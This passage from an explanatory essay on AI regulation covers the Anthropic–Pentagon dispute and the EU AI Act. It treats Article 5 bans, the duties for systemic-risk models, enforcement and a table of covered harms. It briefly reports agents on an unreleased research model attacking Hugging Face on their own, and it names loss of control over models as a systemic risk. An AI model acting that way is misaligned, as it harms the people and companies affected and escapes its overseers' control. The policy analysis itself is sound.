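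A law would also protect people better than a contract. Anthropic's contract bound only customers who wanted Claude, and the Pentagon found another supplier almost at once. Suppliers may also be less willing to insist on limits now. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the Washington ruling could let the government use the 2018 law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

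### What the EU bans

The European Union has written some limits into law. Article 5 of its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI, whether or not the system is an agent. Three of the bans concern the kinds of scoring and surveillance that governments have already used:

- **Social scoring.** Nobody may use AI to rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. A city could not cut someone's housing benefit because of what they post online.
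- **Predicting crime from profiles.** Police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. They may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. So a program may not name a likely burglar from his age and address, but it may help a detective assess a suspect whose phone was near three burgled houses.
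- **Live facial recognition by police in public places.** Police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use first, though in an emergency the police can start immediately and apply within 24 hours.

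The ban on predicting crime applies only to predictions based "solely" on profiling, so a police force could avoid it by adding one relevant fact to a profile and having an officer sign off on the result. If that officer rarely rejects the program's predictions, the suspect is not much better off.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so both of the uses in the Anthropic dispute could fall outside it. An autonomous weapon clearly would, and so would a surveillance system that an intelligence agency used only for national security. But police who used the same system to investigate ordinary crime would have to follow the Act.

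### Duties for the most capable models

Another part of the Act regulates developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Extra duties apply if a model poses "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate for language models multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) by the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data, and then by six. With 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

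6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

That is just over the threshold. The developer then has to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. It names four systemic risks that they must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Loss of control is close to Carlsmith's worry about agents. But help with weapons doesn't require an agent, so the duties also cover some dangers from tools.

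The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to its dangers. A specialised program can be dangerous with much less computing. A genome model such as Evo 2 might not even count as general-purpose, since it works only with DNA.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Article 5 bans discussed here have applied since February 2025. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking them.

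The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of November 2026, it is too early to judge how well the Commission's new powers work.

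A third set of rules in the Act permits "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, under certain conditions. One condition is supervision by people who know about automation bias. These rules had not yet taken effect in late 2026.

### Which harms can these rules reach?

The table applies the Act to harms like those in the earlier cases, as if they had happened in the EU.

| Harm | Article 5 | Systemic-risk duties |
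|---|---|---|
| Benefit scores that count against foreigners | Possibly, as social scoring | No |
| Live facial recognition to catch protesters | Yes, unless an exception applies | No |
| Flagging residents for detention | Partly, but not if the purpose is only national security | No |
| Military target lists | No | No |
| Help with designing a pathogen | No | Yes for large general-purpose models, probably not for specialised ones |
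| Agents that attack a company on their own | No | Yes, if the duties cover the model |

The Dutch benefits model is a borderline case. It added points for lacking Dutch citizenship, which looks like unjustified treatment based on a personal characteristic. But the tax authority could reply that it was only assessing benefit claims, using information from earlier claims. The high-risk rules would fit such a model better once they take effect.

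The Hugging Face break-in shows why a rule on use is not enough for agents. No person was using the agents to attack the company, so a ban on using AI to attack companies would not have required OpenAI's staff to change what they were doing. Duties to test and contain a model are more relevant. However, the Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

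Rules that keep a person in charge of the system have the opposite weakness. According to the Israeli officers, a person approved every name on Lavender's list, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have changed how the army used it. Such a rule would not have prevented the arrests in Xinjiang either, because officials made them.

Rules on use could in principle cover these harms, but here the user is a state. Even in the EU, each member state decides how far regulators can fine its own public authorities. A government can also describe repression as national security, as China did when it called its campaign in Xinjiang a fight against terrorism. European courts could reject that description and stop a government that obeys their rulings. In a country without independent courts, the officials who would enforce a ban on mass surveillance work for the government carrying out the surveillance.
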